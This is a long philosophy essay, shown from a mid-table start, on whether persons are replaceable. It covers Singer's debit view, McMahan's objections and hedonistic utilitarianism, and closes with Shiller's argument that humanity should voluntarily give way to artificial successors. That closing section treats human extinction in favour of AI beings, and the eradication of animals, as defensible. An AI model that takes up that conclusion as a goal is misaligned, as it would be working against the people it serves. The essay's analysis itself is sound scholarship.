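| Ann dies and nobody replaces her | 0 | −100 |
| Bella replaces her, with wants of 100, all satisfied | +100 | −100 |
| Bella replaces her, with wants of 300, all satisfied | +300 | −100 |
| Bella replaces her, with wants of 300, of which 270 are satisfied | +270 | −130 |

If satisfied wants count as gains, replacing Ann with Bella leaves the total unchanged when Bella's wants are as strong as Ann's, and triples it when they are three times as strong. On the debit view, Bella's life contributes zero at best, so it cannot offset Ann's debit of 100, and any want that Bella fails to satisfy adds to that debit.

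The debit view doesn't rule out killing Ann to save people who already exist. Suppose that three hospital patients will die unless they receive her organs, and that each has a desire to live of strength 100. Their desires already count, because the patients already exist. If Ann dies, a desire of strength 100 goes unsatisfied, and if she lives, desires with a total strength of 300 do. A preference utilitarian who wants to spare her has to appeal to something else, such as the fear that such killings would cause, or a general rule against them. So on the debit view Hart's premise is true but his conclusion is false, because existing people's wants can outweigh Ann's but wants created for that purpose can't.

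Singer also used the ledger to explain the asymmetry about having children. A child's wants create a debit, which a happy child's life goes on to clear but which nobody can cancel if the child is miserable. He explained Parfit's two women in the same way, since each has a child whose balance is likely to be worse than that of a child she could easily have had. The same goes for a society that keeps burning cheap fuel. He could therefore condemn all these choices without accepting that happy new lives add to the total.

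But the debit view favours people who want little. Someone whose wants total 50 and who satisfies them all ends at zero, while someone who wants 1,000 and satisfies 900 ends at −100. The view implies that the ambitious person has had the worse life, and that a parent who teaches a child to love the piano creates a debit the child may never clear. Many people would call the ambitious person's life better, even with its disappointments, because it had more in it. The debit view can be made consistent with this judgement only by counting some good other than satisfied preferences.

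### A journey already under way

Singer himself wrote in the second edition of *Practical Ethics* that the ledger "will not do". Hardly anyone satisfies every want, so even a very happy life would end with a small debit, which implies that it would have been better if none of us had been born. He considered allowing a life to overcome its debit once enough of the person's wants are satisfied, perhaps at the level where the person finds life worth living. He thought this a little ad hoc but possibly workable.

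A lot depends on how a life above that level counts. If Bella's life merely breaks even, good lives no longer count as losses, and Ann keeps her protection. If it counts as a credit, that credit can help make up for Ann's death, and Hart can repeat his question. Singer spoke only of overcoming the negative entry, which suggests that such a life would break even.

He then offered a different image, which he had developed in a 1987 essay called *Life's Uncertain Voyage*. Suppose he is thinking of trekking to Thyangboche Monastery in Nepal. He will be slightly disappointed if the Nepalese government bans tourism while he is still considering the trip, much more disappointed if he has already arranged time off work and bought a non-refundable ticket, and more disappointed still if he has walked most of the way. Similarly, deciding not to have a child stops a journey before anyone has set out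 on it, which is not seriously wrong. As a person makes plans and works towards them, cutting the journey short becomes worse. Near the end of life, when people have done most of what they are going to do, death may be less of a tragedy again.

The journey metaphor was meant to explain the same things as the ledger without implying that we would all have been better off unborn. On this view, people like Ann are not replaceable because their journeys have begun. Having a miserable child is wrong because it starts a journey that is bound to end in frustration. The two women act equally wrongly because each sends out a traveller with worse prospects than another she could have sent. Their children were replaceable before their journeys began, but no one has a duty to keep sending out new travellers.

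Singer warned against taking either metaphor, the ledger or the journey, too literally, and the journey fits some of these cases better than others. The child with the genetic defect, who suffers and dies before its second birthday, never makes any plans that could fail. Having that child is wrong because of its pain, which the journey metaphor leaves out. The ledger fits this case better, since a baby in pain wants the pain to stop.

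A greater difficulty is that the image does not answer Hart. It explains why it is worse to stop a traveller near the monastery than one who is still at home with a map. Hart could agree and then ask whether the loss is made good if stopping her lets someone else set out and complete the whole trek. The Nepal story is also persuasive partly because the trekker who is turned back has to live with his disappointment and the cost of his ticket, whereas Ann, killed in her sleep, feels nothing. Singer can say that what matters is that Ann's plans still fail, but that is his original argument about thwarted wants, which still needs the fourth step. In the third edition he went back to the ledger, and tried to avoid its bleak result by allowing that some things, such as pleasure, have value whether or not anyone wants them.

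### A much better replacement

In her response to Singer, Leslie Francis argued that for a utilitarian, greater credits in the ledger can surely override a debit unless debits have a kind of absolute weight, which she found implausible. So thwarting a preference might leave a permanent debit and still be justified. In his reply, Singer agreed that credits can outweigh debits. He limited his claim about farm animals to replacement by an equally good life, and accepted that it "does not show that it cannot be justifiable" to kill one being to make way for a much better life.

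This concession applies to persons as well as animals. Ann's desire to live is far stronger than any expectation a cow may have, so her replacement would have to be much better than a cow's would. That is a difference of degree, like the differences in foresight that Singer conceded to Gruen. If so, self-consciousness raises the standard a replacement must meet, to a very high level for most adults, but does not divide the replaceable from the irreplaceable.

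The concession is surprising given the table, because on the debit view alone Bella's life scores no better with wants of 300 than with wants of 100. Satisfying her wants cannot earn a credit, so the credit has to come from something else, such as her pleasure. Suppose that Ann's remaining life holds 50 units of pleasure and her thwarted wants count as a debit of 100, if the two can be put on one scale. A newcomer with 50 units of pleasure does not make up for killing her, but one with more than 150 does. Two or three newcomers could also supply that much pleasure together.

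Another respondent, Mark Bernstein, asked what a preference utilitarian who accepts the total view could say against killing Bernstein himself to make way for someone who is "virtually my clone" and who would satisfy more preferences than he would. Singer replied, as he had to Hart, that the clone's preferences would be new, and that satisfying them would only cancel the debits incurred by creating them. He added that he did not understand why it mattered that the replacement was a clone.

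Some of our wants can be fulfilled by other people, and this may affect how replaceable we are. Ann wants to go on living, which nobody else can do for her. But she may also want her children to be safe and her planned pictures to exist, and a near-copy of her who arrived already grown could look after the children and paint the pictures. If Ann's wants total 100 and these make up 40, replacing her with the near-copy would leave a debit of 60 instead of 100. That is still a loss, so Singer's verdict stands. But a man who lives entirely for a cause, and would not mind who advanced it, would be much easier to replace than someone who mainly wants to see how her own life turns out, and that seems an odd reason to treat him worse.

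Bernstein also doubted that satisfying a preference is good in itself, and thought it good only if the preference deserves satisfying. Singer wanted a fuller account of what makes a desire unworthy, but said he was now more open to the idea that some things are good regardless of anyone's present preferences. That idea would change the comparison between Ann and Bella. If seeing one's children grow up is good because it is worth wanting, it should be as good in Bella's life as in Ann's, and the newness of Bella's wants seems to be no reason to leave it out of the comparison.

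### Wants that are reasons to stay alive

Singer's case for the debit view relies heavily on the example of thirst, and McMahan argues that thirst is unlike the desires that matter most to us. He uses a distinction from Bernard Williams's *Problems of the Self* (1973) between conditional and categorical desires. A conditional desire matters only if the person who has it is going to be alive. Ann would like not to have toothache next week, but that gives her no reason to be alive next week. Her desire to see her children grow up is categorical, because it gives her a reason to stay alive in order to satisfy it.

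McMahan accepts the debit view for conditional desires. Curing a toothache only removes something bad, and we have no reason to give people toothaches so that we can cure them. Quenching thirst is usually like this too, although McMahan says from experience that a drink can be intensely pleasurable to someone dehydrated enough.

He thinks the debit view is wrong about categorical desires. A baby starts with no desires and at first acquires only conditional ones. Categorical desires, which give it a reason to go on living, come later, as its mind matures. Suppose that acquiring such a desire puts a person in a bad state, and that satisfying it only brings her back to neutral. If satisfied preferences are the only good, then getting what she wanted has never made Ann's life better than neutral, and no one's life could be good.

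No plausible preference utilitarianism can accept this, so McMahan concludes that satisfying a new categorical desire must count as a gain. If it is a gain when the desire arises in someone who already exists, it should also be a gain when someone creates a person who will have it. Bella's satisfactions then count as credits, as in the middle column of the table, and Hart's objection succeeds.

One reply is that new desires are good for Ann because they serve desires she already has. When she discovered painting at 20, she already wanted an interesting life, and painting gave her one. In Singer's example of the walk before dinner, the appetite likewise serves an existing wish for pleasure. McMahan answers that this gives up the idea that preferences are what make a life good. On the debit view, a good life could consist only in satisfying the more specific desires that Ann already had. She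 would have no reason to want new ones if satisfying them would do her no good and she might fail to satisfy them.

He adds that having an unsatisfied desire is often not a privation. He quotes Bertrand Russell's *The Conquest of Happiness* (1930), in which a man rich enough to gratify every whim without effort is still unhappy. Russell explains that being without some of the things we want is an indispensable part of happiness. Ann may enjoy being halfway through a picture more than having finished it. If so, her unfinished picture is not a privation in the way an empty glass is.

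The comparison with thirst creates another problem, which McMahan only touches on when he suggests that losing a frustrated desire might end the privation. That seems right about thirst. If a thirsty man dies, there is no longer any thirst to relieve, and it would be strange to count his wish for a drink as a remaining debit. But on the debit view, Ann's desire to live must still count as a debit after she dies, because otherwise killing her would cancel it. So Singer needs her desire to be like thirst in that satisfying it adds nothing, but unlike thirst in that the debit remains after her death.

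Promises would be a better model, because keeping a promise is important, but nobody thinks we should make more promises just to keep them. A promise to someone can also still bind us after she has died. A preference utilitarian could say that we owe it to people to satisfy the wants they have, but owe nothing to people we might create. On this view, satisfying a want can still do more than return its owner to neutral. Seeing her children grow up can be a positive good for Ann, even though we have no reason to create Bella so that she can have the same good.

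McMahan considers a similar view, the prior-existence view applied to preferences. He objects that it gives us no preference-based reason not to create a person whose every desire would go unsatisfied. He suggests that Singer could have answered by adding impersonal reasons against creating misery, and that the result would have been better than the debit view. But promises are also awkward for utilitarians, because if the reason not to kill Ann is that we owe her something, it is no longer obvious that we should weigh that reason against other people's wants and minimize unsatisfied wants overall.

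Singer no longer defends the argument in this form. He has since become a hedonistic utilitarian, so Ann's desire to live no longer has direct weight for him. His 2014 book with de Lazari-Radek discusses replaceability only briefly and reaches no firm conclusion. McMahan has come to think that this change of theory makes no difference to what Singer can consistently hold about replaceability, because preference utilitarianism had not shown that persons are irreplaceable either.

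## A universe with people in it and an empty one

On the debit view, satisfying a want adds nothing and leaving it unsatisfied counts as a loss. That was supposed to show why Bella's life could not make up for Ann's. Singer compares two universes to ask what the view implies about whether anyone should exist at all. The Nonsentient Universe never contains any sentient life. The Peopled Universe contains several billion self-conscious beings who love one another, bring up children, do work they find meaningful, and write music as good as Mozart's. They look after their forests and relieve many kinds of suffering. But they are mortal, and they can't satisfy all their desires.

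If only preferences matter and the debit view of them is right, the Nonsentient Universe is better than the Peopled Universe. Suppose each of five billion people has preferences with a total strength of 1,000, of which 990 is satisfied. Each life then scores −10, so the Peopled Universe scores −50 billion and the Nonsentient Universe scores zero. With ten billion such people, the score would be −100 billion. Love and music affect the score only by cancelling the debits created by people's preferences for them.

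This amounts to antinatalism, the view that it is wrong to create people. The debit view supports a qualified form of it, because the wants of existing people count too. A couple's longing for a child may outweigh the few wants that the child will never satisfy. But the child's own happiness would never be a reason to have the child. In his discussion of climate change, Singer mentions an option he calls Party & Go, in which the people now alive enjoy themselves and leave no descendants. If nobody minded belonging to the last generation, the debit view would favour Party & Go over cheap fuel and sustainability, because both would lead to centuries of people with some unmet wants.

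### A second kind of value

Singer's usual method in ethics is to imagine himself in the position of everyone his choice affects. Hare used a similar method to argue against abortion. Because he was glad that his parents had not aborted him, he thought that, other things being equal, people should not abort a fetus that would grow into someone who enjoyed life. Singer replies that when we imagine being someone who exists, we find wants that we can satisfy or thwart, but someone who may never exist has no wants yet. So this method can't show that the Peopled Universe is better than the empty one.

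He finds it obvious that the Peopled Universe is better, so he distinguishes two kinds of value. Preference-dependent value belongs to particular beings and depends on what they want, while preference-independent value does not depend on what anyone wants. Pleasure is his main example of the second kind, but he also allows for love, friendship, knowledge and the appreciation of beauty. If each person's life has 60 units of preference-independent value and a debit of 10, and we can measure both on one scale, the Peopled Universe is much better.

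The philosopher Jan Narveson, responding to the chapter, denied that any value is independent of preferences. He thought people who prefer an empty universe just have odd preferences, which they are entitled to. Singer answered that having a right to say something does not make it true. He thought it an open question whether moral judgments can be true in the way that claims about the climate can, and he recommended Parfit's arguments that they can. But he had already allowed that a preference utilitarian could insist that the empty universe is as good as the peopled one, and explain our reluctance to agree as a product of our evolved instinct to reproduce and care for our children.

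The debit view explained why a couple have no duty to have a happy child, since satisfying the child's wants would only cancel the debit made by creating them. The addition also undermines this explanation, because once the child's pleasure has value of its own, the couple have a reason to have the child. Francis worried about what this would mean for population, and Singer replied that it depends on what one thinks has value. Someone who thinks the greatest value lies in experiences of solitude in vast tracts of wilderness, for example, would want few people. That is true, but most people who believe in preference-independent value will count ordinary happiness, so on their view the couple still have a reason to have the child.

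The Happy Sheep Universe raises a problem for hedonists in particular. Its only sentient beings are sheep with plenty of grass. Lambs play in the fields, grow up and have lambs of their own, and when these are mature the parents die quickly and without suffering. A hedonist must prefer this universe to the empty one, and so does Singer. But a hedonist must also prefer it to the Peopled Universe if the sheep's universe has a greater surplus of pleasure over pain. If a person's life holds 60 units and a sheep's 5, then thirteen sheep are better than one person, and a universe with enough sheep is better than one with any given number of people like Mozart. A hedonist could follow John Stuart Mill, who held that some kinds of pleasure are worth more than others, so that no amount of grazing equals a human life. Singer's mixed theory allows a simpler answer, that the sheep have pleasure but no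 knowledge, music or meaningful work.

### Two ways to rank the values

Singer admitted that mixing two kinds of value gives up one of the great advantages of utilitarianism, because a theory with one value never has to explain how to trade it off against another. He found it hard to say what we should do when the two conflict. Frey complained that Singer had combined pleasure and preferences without arguing that they could form a consistent theory. Sztybel was more forgiving, and said that a theory should not ignore a real kind of value just to stay simple.

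McMahan makes a more damaging objection, that no ranking of the two values gives Singer what he wants. The argument runs as follows.

1. Every person who comes into existence will have some unmet wants, and on the debit view these are a loss that satisfied wants can't make up for.
2. Only the preference-independent value in the person's life, such as happiness, could make up for it.
3. Suppose preference-dependent value has lexical priority. Then no amount of happiness can make up for even one unmet want, and creating people is wrong.
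4. Suppose instead that the two values trade off. Then enough happiness can make up for unmet wants, including someone's want to go on living.
5. In that case, some number of happy new lives would make up for killing Ann.
6. So Singer must accept either that creating people is wrong or that persons are replaceable.

Singer might try to avoid both results by giving unmet wants a great deal of weight but not lexical priority. The table illustrates this proposal with invented figures. Each newcomer's life contains 60 units of happiness and a debit of 10. Killing Ann destroys 50 units of happiness and leaves a debit of 100.

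| Happiness that offsets one unit of debit | Result of creating one newcomer | Result of killing Ann | Newcomers it takes to make up for Ann |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +50 | −150 | 3 |
| 3 | +30 | −350 | 12 |
| 5 | +10 | −550 | 55 |
| 5.9 | +1 | −640 | 640 |
| 6 | 0 | −650 | No number is enough |
| 7 | −10 | −750 | No number is enough |

Heavier debits make killing Ann harder to justify, but whenever it is good to create a newcomer, creating enough of them makes up for her death. At a rate of exactly 6, creating a person with one of these very good lives is neutral, so no number of them would justify killing her. But it would still be good to create slightly happier people, and enough of them would justify it. Above 6, creating people with these very good lives becomes wrong.

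McMahan's conclusion is about numbers, so it does not mean that one Bella could replace Ann. But the argument does rule out Singer's claim that the mixed theory lets him say persons are irreplaceable.

### Looking for a way out

Singer's abandoned compromise applies the total view to merely conscious beings and the prior-existence view to persons. No number of new people could then make up for killing Ann, and their unmet wants would be no reason against creating them. But new sheep would still count in full, so enough happy sheep could make up for killing her. The compromise also implies that the Happy Sheep Universe would be better than the empty one but the Peopled Universe would not, which is hard to accept.

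McMahan suggests a better repair. Singer could drop the debit view and treat the satisfaction of a want as a positive good, while counting only the wants of those who exist or will exist whatever we choose. He would keep preference-independent value for everyone else. A newcomer's few unmet wants would then not count against creating her, and her happiness would count in favour. If her life would be miserable, the impersonal badness of her misery would count against creating her. Ann's wants would have priority over the happiness of possible people, but as McMahan describes it, the priority is not absolute. A utilitarian who accepts this view must therefore still allow killing Ann if that would bring enough well-off people, or even enough well-off animals, into existence.

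A utilitarian could go further and make the priority lexical. This escapes the dilemma, because creating happy people is permissible but no number of them can make up for killing Ann. But all her other wants then have the same priority, as do everyone else's. A woman who would rather not wait three months to conceive has a reason that outweighs any benefit to the child she would have had by waiting. People who would like cheaper fuel have a reason that outweighs centuries of better lives, if different people would live them. Singer introduced preference-independent value partly to condemn the choice to burn cheap fuel, and with lexical priority that value could hardly ever condemn it.

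The natural response is to give lexical priority only to the desire to go on living, but this leads to a circle unless the defender gives up something else. Suppose that sparing enough existing people a bad headache would be worth Ann's death. Suppose also that enough happiness in new lives would be worth those headaches, since the wish to avoid a headache no longer has lexical priority. Then creating the new lives is better than preventing the headaches, and preventing the headaches is better than saving Ann, but creating the new lives is not better than saving Ann. Someone could avoid the circle by denying, as many people do, that any number of headaches could outweigh a life. But Singer told Frey that at the most fundamental level all desires go on the same scales.

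Step 5 also assumes that each new happy life adds as much value as the last. A utilitarian could deny this and say that extra happy lives add less and less, with their combined value approaching a ceiling. A universe with people in it would still be far better than an empty one, but where billions of happy people already exist, more of them would add too little to make up for killing anyone. This view works only if it is combined with McMahan's repair, because if new people's unmet wants still counted in full, creating another person would become wrong once the population was large. The view would also make the value of a child's happiness depend on how many people lived in distant centuries and places unconnected to the child. And Ann would be safe only in a crowded universe. If she were the last person alive, and the Peopled Universe could come about only if somebody killed her, nearly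 all the value that happy lives can add would count in favour of killing her.

The ceiling therefore does better than the other repairs, but it makes Ann's protection depend on how many other people there are. A utilitarian who wants to protect her however many others there are has to give preferences a priority that causes problems elsewhere.

### Singer the hedonist

Singer gave up the mixed theory soon after publishing it. He began to doubt preference utilitarianism around the time the third edition of *Practical Ethics* (2011) was due, and in his 2025 foreword he gives this as his excuse for the awkward combination. He says that McMahan's essay "ably indicates the difficulties that this combination gets me into", which comes close to conceding the objection, at least as it applies to that edition. While he was writing *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014) with the philosopher Katarzyna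 de Lazari-Radek, their discussions persuaded him that hedonistic utilitarianism is the most defensible form of utilitarianism.

Singer also changed his mind about the basis of ethics. He had derived preference utilitarianism from Hare's idea that a moral judgment is a kind of command that the speaker is willing to apply to everyone, but he now thinks there are objective moral truths. In a 2020 podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Peter Singer on Speciesism, Lockdown Ethics, and Controversial Ideas*, he traced part of the change to one of Parfit's examples. A man dislikes pain as much as anyone but does not care, in advance, about pain on any Tuesday, so he chooses torture next Tuesday over a mild headache today. When Tuesday comes, he hates it. Singer had believed that reason only helps us get what we happen to want, which would mean that the man makes no mistake. He now thinks the man is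 plainly irrational. If preferences can be irrational, it is less clear why ethics should aim to satisfy them.

Hedonism lets Singer avoid McMahan's dilemma because it recognizes only one value, which leaves nothing to rank. But it also removes the reason he had given for protecting Ann. Zuolo (2016), in *What's the Point of Self-consciousness?*, quotes a passage from the 2014 book according to which the difference between beings with and without self-awareness is "not intrinsically significant" for a hedonist. Self-aware beings may be capable of greater pleasure, but presumably also of greater misery. On this view, killing humans is generally worse than killing animals because it causes more grief to those close to the victim and more anxiety to others. Zuolo concludes that this account endorses replaceability even more clearly than the old one.

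That conclusion follows if a hedonist accepts the total view. Bella would then need only to match Ann's 50 units of happiness, and Ann's wish to live would add nothing. McMahan argues that a hedonist could instead take the prior-existence view and reject replacement altogether. The 2014 book adopts neither view, but it suggests that someone unsure about the prior-existence view might give possible lives 10 per cent of the usual weight. Each newcomer with 60 units would then add 6, so nine of them would be enough to replace Ann. On all of these versions, the same kind of consideration protects Ann and a cow, though Ann will usually have more happiness to lose and more people to mourn her.

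The killing causes no grief or anxiety if nobody finds out about it. *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism* (Singer and de Lazari-Radek 2016) argues that it can be right, in rare circumstances, to break a good public rule as long as the breach stays secret. It rejects the philosopher Brad Hooker's view that right and wrong depend on which public rules would be best. Zuolo objects that Singer has not shown that such exceptions to the rule against killing would be rare. They probably would be rare, because a killer would have to be sure of secrecy, of how two lives would go, and that only one of them was possible. But we have assumed all of this in Ann's case.

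Parfit imagined a shipwreck in which you can save either yourself or a stranger who has longer to live. He thought you could have sufficient reason to save yourself even if doing so was wrong. Singer and de Lazari-Radek disagree, because they think all reasons for action are impartial and the stranger has more to lose. Both people in the shipwreck already exist, so the case is not directly about replacement. But if possible happiness counts in full, the same reasoning implies that Ann herself ought to accept being replaced by a happier Bella.

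They support their impartial view by arguing that evolution explains our partiality to ourselves and our families, which gives us a reason to distrust that partiality. Someone might say the same about our reluctance to see Ann replaced, since we would expect evolution to make us care more about the people around us than about people who might exist. But the judgment that the Peopled Universe is better than the empty one is open to the same doubt, since Singer had admitted that it might come from an instinct to reproduce. If we distrust both judgments, the replaceability argument gives us no reason to replace Ann.

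Singer still sometimes speaks as if plans made a difference in themselves. In the 2020 interview, as Hear This Idea quotes him, he said that to kill a normal human with plans for the future is "to wrong that human in a way that you can't wrong" a less future-directed being. A hedonist can explain why the human usually loses more, because having and pursuing plans brings pleasure over many years. But a larger loss of the same kind does not fit well with the idea of a distinct wrong. He may have been using everyday language for a general audience. The 2025 foreword asks critics of his older work to take account of his hedonism, but does not say whether he now thinks persons are replaceable.

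### Constraints on killing

Like Singer, McMahan believes there is a moral reason to create someone who will have a good life rather than create nobody, so he can't protect Ann by denying that Bella's happiness matters. He prefers not to call this reason impersonal, because a good life is good for the person who lives it, even though she would not have been worse off had she never existed. On his account of interests, the reason to keep Ann alive is much stronger than the reason to create Bella, so he can reject replacing one person with one newcomer. But the reasons to create a very large number of newcomers could still outweigh the reason to keep Ann alive, which is one of his reasons for rejecting every form of utilitarianism.

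McMahan adds a deontological constraint against killing or harming anyone who has not made themselves liable to it, as a murderous attacker might. The constraint can forbid an act even when the act would make the world better, since it is not counted as an extra loss in the sum. So he can agree that a world with a million happy newcomers would be better than a world with Ann, and still deny that anyone may kill her to bring it about. A consistent utilitarian can't say this, because utilitarians hold that we should always choose the better outcome.

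These constraints apply only to beings with a certain moral status, which depends on their psychological capacities and comes in degrees. McMahan holds that harming a person requires a stronger justification than harming a merely conscious animal just as badly. He thinks there may be no constraint against killing a fetus, although there are constraints against injuring one in ways that would set back its interests once it had acquired a higher status. Cows and newborn babies can therefore be replaceable even though they have some interests and some status, while persons in practice are not.

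Because status comes in degrees, the account draws no sharp line. A two-year-old is beginning to have a sense of itself and wants things that take time to get, but its capacities are well short of its mother's. It seems to follow that the constraint against killing the child is weaker than the one against killing its mother. Most people would reject that and regard killing the child as at least as bad. McMahan could reply that a weaker constraint may still be strong enough to forbid any replacement that might actually arise, but he does not say how quickly the constraint strengthens as a child develops.

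The constraint also applies only to killing and harming. Suppose a hospital can either treat Ann's illness or spend the money on fertility treatment that will let ten couples have children. If it chooses the fertility treatment, it lets Ann die but does not kill her. Only the stronger reason to serve existing interests then favours her, and if large enough numbers could outweigh that reason in the case of killing, they could presumably do so here too. Ten children are unlikely to be enough, given how strong McMahan thinks a person's interest in living is. But his account protects Ann much better against being killed to make room for others than against being left to die for the same reason.

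McMahan also believes that every constraint, including the one against killing, can in principle give way, so he accepts that replacing a person could be permissible in extreme conditions. He suggests that it is perhaps enough if this never happens in practice. He does not describe the conditions, but Singer's universes provide a possible example. Suppose again that Ann is the last person alive, and that somebody must kill her for the Peopled Universe to exist instead of the Nonsentient one. Anyone who thinks that the Peopled Universe is much better, and that no constraint is absolute, will find it hard to say that killing her must be wrong. Someone who thinks the constraint is absolute can say that it is wrong, but must accept that the universe should stay empty after her death for the sake of the years she has left.

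## A human species that gives way to artificial successors

McMahan's constraint protects Ann because replacing her would require killing her. But one population can replace another without any killing. If people stopped having children and raised some other kind of being instead, the human species would end in little more than a century, and everyone now alive could still die of old age. The philosopher Derek Shiller argues in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) that we should do something like this once we can create artificial beings with much better lives than ours.

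He assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds that match natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness, creativity, and the capacity for happiness and close relationships. He also assumes that builders will find it fairly easy to leave out our vices. Evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made anyone happy, so people age, want things they cannot have, and treat each other cruelly. Artificial beings could be wise, caring, good-humoured and permanently healthy.

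Shiller admits that artificial consciousness is the most controversial part of his argument, and he defends its possibility only briefly, in a footnote. If neurons control everything we do, and engineers can copy what neurons do, engineers should be able to build something that acts like us. We credit other animals with experiences when similar processes make them behave like us, and he thinks we would feel considerable pressure to say the same of an artificial creature.

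### From not harming the future to helping it

Shiller starts from a judgement like the one in Singer's climate example, that it would be wrong to go on heating the planet for our own gain when this will do far greater harm to later generations. He generalises this into the Future Nonmaleficence Principle, on which we should not improve our own well-being by doing comparatively far greater harm to future generations, even if our choice affects who will exist.

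His argument also needs a principle about benefit, the Future Beneficence Principle. Under this principle, we should make later generations much better off whenever we would give up comparatively little by doing so, again even if this changes who will exist. He thinks anyone who accepts the principle about harm will find it hard to reject this one.

One could reject it by saying that polluters make the future worse, while people who decline to make a sacrifice only allow it to be worse than it could have been. Shiller finds this distinction between doing and allowing suspect. He thinks much of its appeal comes from the difference between intending a result and foreseeing it, and neither principle involves intentions.

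Another way is to say that we must not lower anyone's well-being but need not raise it. The non-identity problem helps him here, because polluters bring a worse-off population into existence in place of a better-off one, without lowering the well-being of any particular person in later centuries. If that is what makes pollution wrong, the same comparison seems to favour the better-off population when we would have to give something up.

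Shiller adds that nearly every large policy has both good and bad effects in the far future. If we had to avoid the bad effects and could give no weight to the good ones, we could adopt hardly any policy.

A critic could still say that we must not make the future worse than it would otherwise be, though we need not make it better. Shiller answers that when the future depends so heavily on what we choose, there may be no baseline to compare it with. This answer is less convincing about succession than about climate policy, because most people would say that history has a default in which people go on having children. But a default is only what happens if we choose not to change anything, and the critic still has to explain why that choice needs no defence.

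With the principle in place, the rest of the argument is short.

1. Artificial beings could have much better lives than human beings do.
2. Land, energy, materials and effort are limited, and artificial beings could make better use of them.
3. Letting them succeed us need not cost the people now alive very much.
4. We should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when the cost to us is comparatively low.
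5. So we should bring about our own extinction and devote our resources to creating and sustaining them.

Julian Savulescu, an Australian philosopher, had already argued that parents should choose, from the children they could have, the one they expect to have the best life. Shiller says that this principle would provide most of the argument for artificial successors, since it doesn't require the child to be human. But it covers only the next generation, and a lasting utopia would also benefit every generation after that.

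### Births without deaths

Shiller says that his proposal does not justify forcing extinction on people who oppose it, and does not involve anyone's suicide. The species could end with a single generation whose children are all artificial, or gradually, with each generation having far fewer human children than the last. He does not claim that anyone should stop people from having human children. He allows that a right to reproductive autonomy may entitle each couple to decide for themselves, and that people who decline to be replaced may not be doing anything wrong. He claims only that giving way to artificial successors would be "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species".

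An example shows how giving way to artificial successors differs from killing and replacing people. The whole population is ten people, each with 30 units of welfare still to come. They are about to have ten human children, whose lives will contain 60 units each, but they could instead have ten artificial children, whose lives will contain 90 each. Scores are measured relative to the outcome in which they have human children.

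| What happens | Total view | Prior-existence view |
|---|---|---|
| The ten live out their lives and have human children | 0 | 0 |
| The ten live out their lives and have artificial children | +300 | 0 |
| Somebody kills the ten and creates the artificial children | 0 | −300 |

On the prior-existence view, the killing is wrong, as it was with the cow and with Ann. But the view gives no reason to object to the second row, because whether either set of children exists depends on what the ten choose. It also gives no reason to create the artificial children, or to avoid creating them if their lives would be miserable.

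Other defences against replaceability also require a victim. Regan's claim to respectful treatment belongs to an existing animal, as does the interest in staying alive that McMahan describes. On Singer's debit view, a human child whom nobody conceives has no wants to thwart. McMahan's point about numbers even supports Shiller's argument. If a couple has an artificial child instead of a human one, the number who will ever live stays the same, so Parfit's principle Q applies and ranks the outcome with the better-off child higher.

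The argument is most vulnerable where it conflicts with the wishes of people now alive. For many people, having children is among the most important things in their lives, and many want human life to continue after them. The Future Beneficence Principle applies only when the sacrifice required of us is comparatively small. Shiller replies that the last humans need not feel lonely or desperate, since they would have each other and their artificial children. That may be true of people who come to love those children as their own. Others may feel a loss that no companionship can make up for, and if enough people feel this way, the principle does not apply.

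The total view explains why we should choose the better-off successors, but its supporters can't treat Shiller's exclusions as firm. If killing the ten people early made room for enough additional artificial lives, the total view would favour it. Shiller avoids this by leaving open what explains our duties to the future and by limiting how much they can require us to sacrifice. Someone who accepts his conclusion because of the total view can't do either.

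In another footnote, Shiller mentions a stronger claim that he finds about as plausible: we should also eradicate all animal life on Earth, to end the suffering of wild animals. Since animals can't be persuaded not to breed, someone would have to sterilise or kill them, and killing them brings back the questions about replaceability that the human case avoids.

### Imperfection, improvement and variety

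Shiller considers the objection that our imperfections make our lives better. An achievement may be worthwhile only if we could have failed, and a being that always got what it wanted might be happy but have a life without much meaning. He agrees that obstacles matter, but thinks it extremely unlikely that humans happen to have just the right amount of misery. We do not teach our children to manage money badly so that they will value solvency later. If some imperfections are good, designers could include them by making creatures that die, have gambling problems, or look for romantic love and usually fail to find it. It is less clear that anyone should do this, since we would think badly of parents who gave a child a gambling problem to improve its character.

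A more practical objection is that we could improve human beings instead. Medicine may one day cure most diseases and delay death, and genetic changes might make us kinder. Shiller expects starting from scratch to be easier. Evolution did not make our bodies easy to repair, and our traits depend on complicated interactions between genes and environment, so removing one fault may cause others. He adds that artificial intelligence is advancing much faster than our ability to fix our own faults. But his argument needs artificial beings to be happy, and progress towards intelligence is not necessarily progress towards happiness. His stronger reply is that even perfected humans would need food and space, and we already farm a large share of the Earth's surface.

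The last objection is that human beings add to the variety of the world, as gorillas and blue whales do. Shiller replies that designers could make artificial creatures far more varied than people, and that it may be unfair to create people with worse lives just to increase variety. He adds that humans have destroyed so much natural diversity that it would be better to house a large artificial population on part of the Earth and let the rest go back to nature. This last reply doesn't fit well with his suggestion that we might eradicate the animals.

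He also replies that we could keep a token number of people in small communities. But if a few thousand people would use only a trivial share of the world's resources, ending the species would free almost none, so his argument may support a very small human population rather than extinction.

### Where a sceptic can resist

Shiller accepts that some readers will treat his argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions. He suggests they could deny that artificial minds are possible, or that we could ever know we had made one. *The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) takes a position of this kind, holding that artificial entities cannot understand the true meaning of fear, joy, suffering and love. Shiller thinks doubt about what we could know is very reasonable, but he calls relying on it a precarious position for anyone who strongly dislikes his conclusion, because it leaves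 the moral question unanswered and a better understanding of minds might remove the doubt.

Sceptics can also argue that we do not owe future generations much, a view that Shiller says few people accept. Or they can argue that something about human beings is irreplaceable. Shiller considers naturalness, meaning that undirected natural forces produced us, and says it would be ad hoc to treat this as a chief virtue.

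The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that we have reason to keep valuable things that already exist, even when we could replace them with something somewhat better. Johann Frick has argued that humanity has a value of its own that gives us reason to ensure its survival. On a view like Cohen's, someone can accept that artificial lives would be better and still have a reason to want human life to continue, though that reason can be outweighed. In the online essay *Alignment and succession*, an imagined critic compares succession to replacing a forest with one made of plastic plants. The essay replies that a plastic forest would obviously be worse, and asks how hard the critic has tried to imagine a better one. It adds that logging and disease have already greatly changed American forests. But past logging doesn't make the fate of the remaining trees unimportant.

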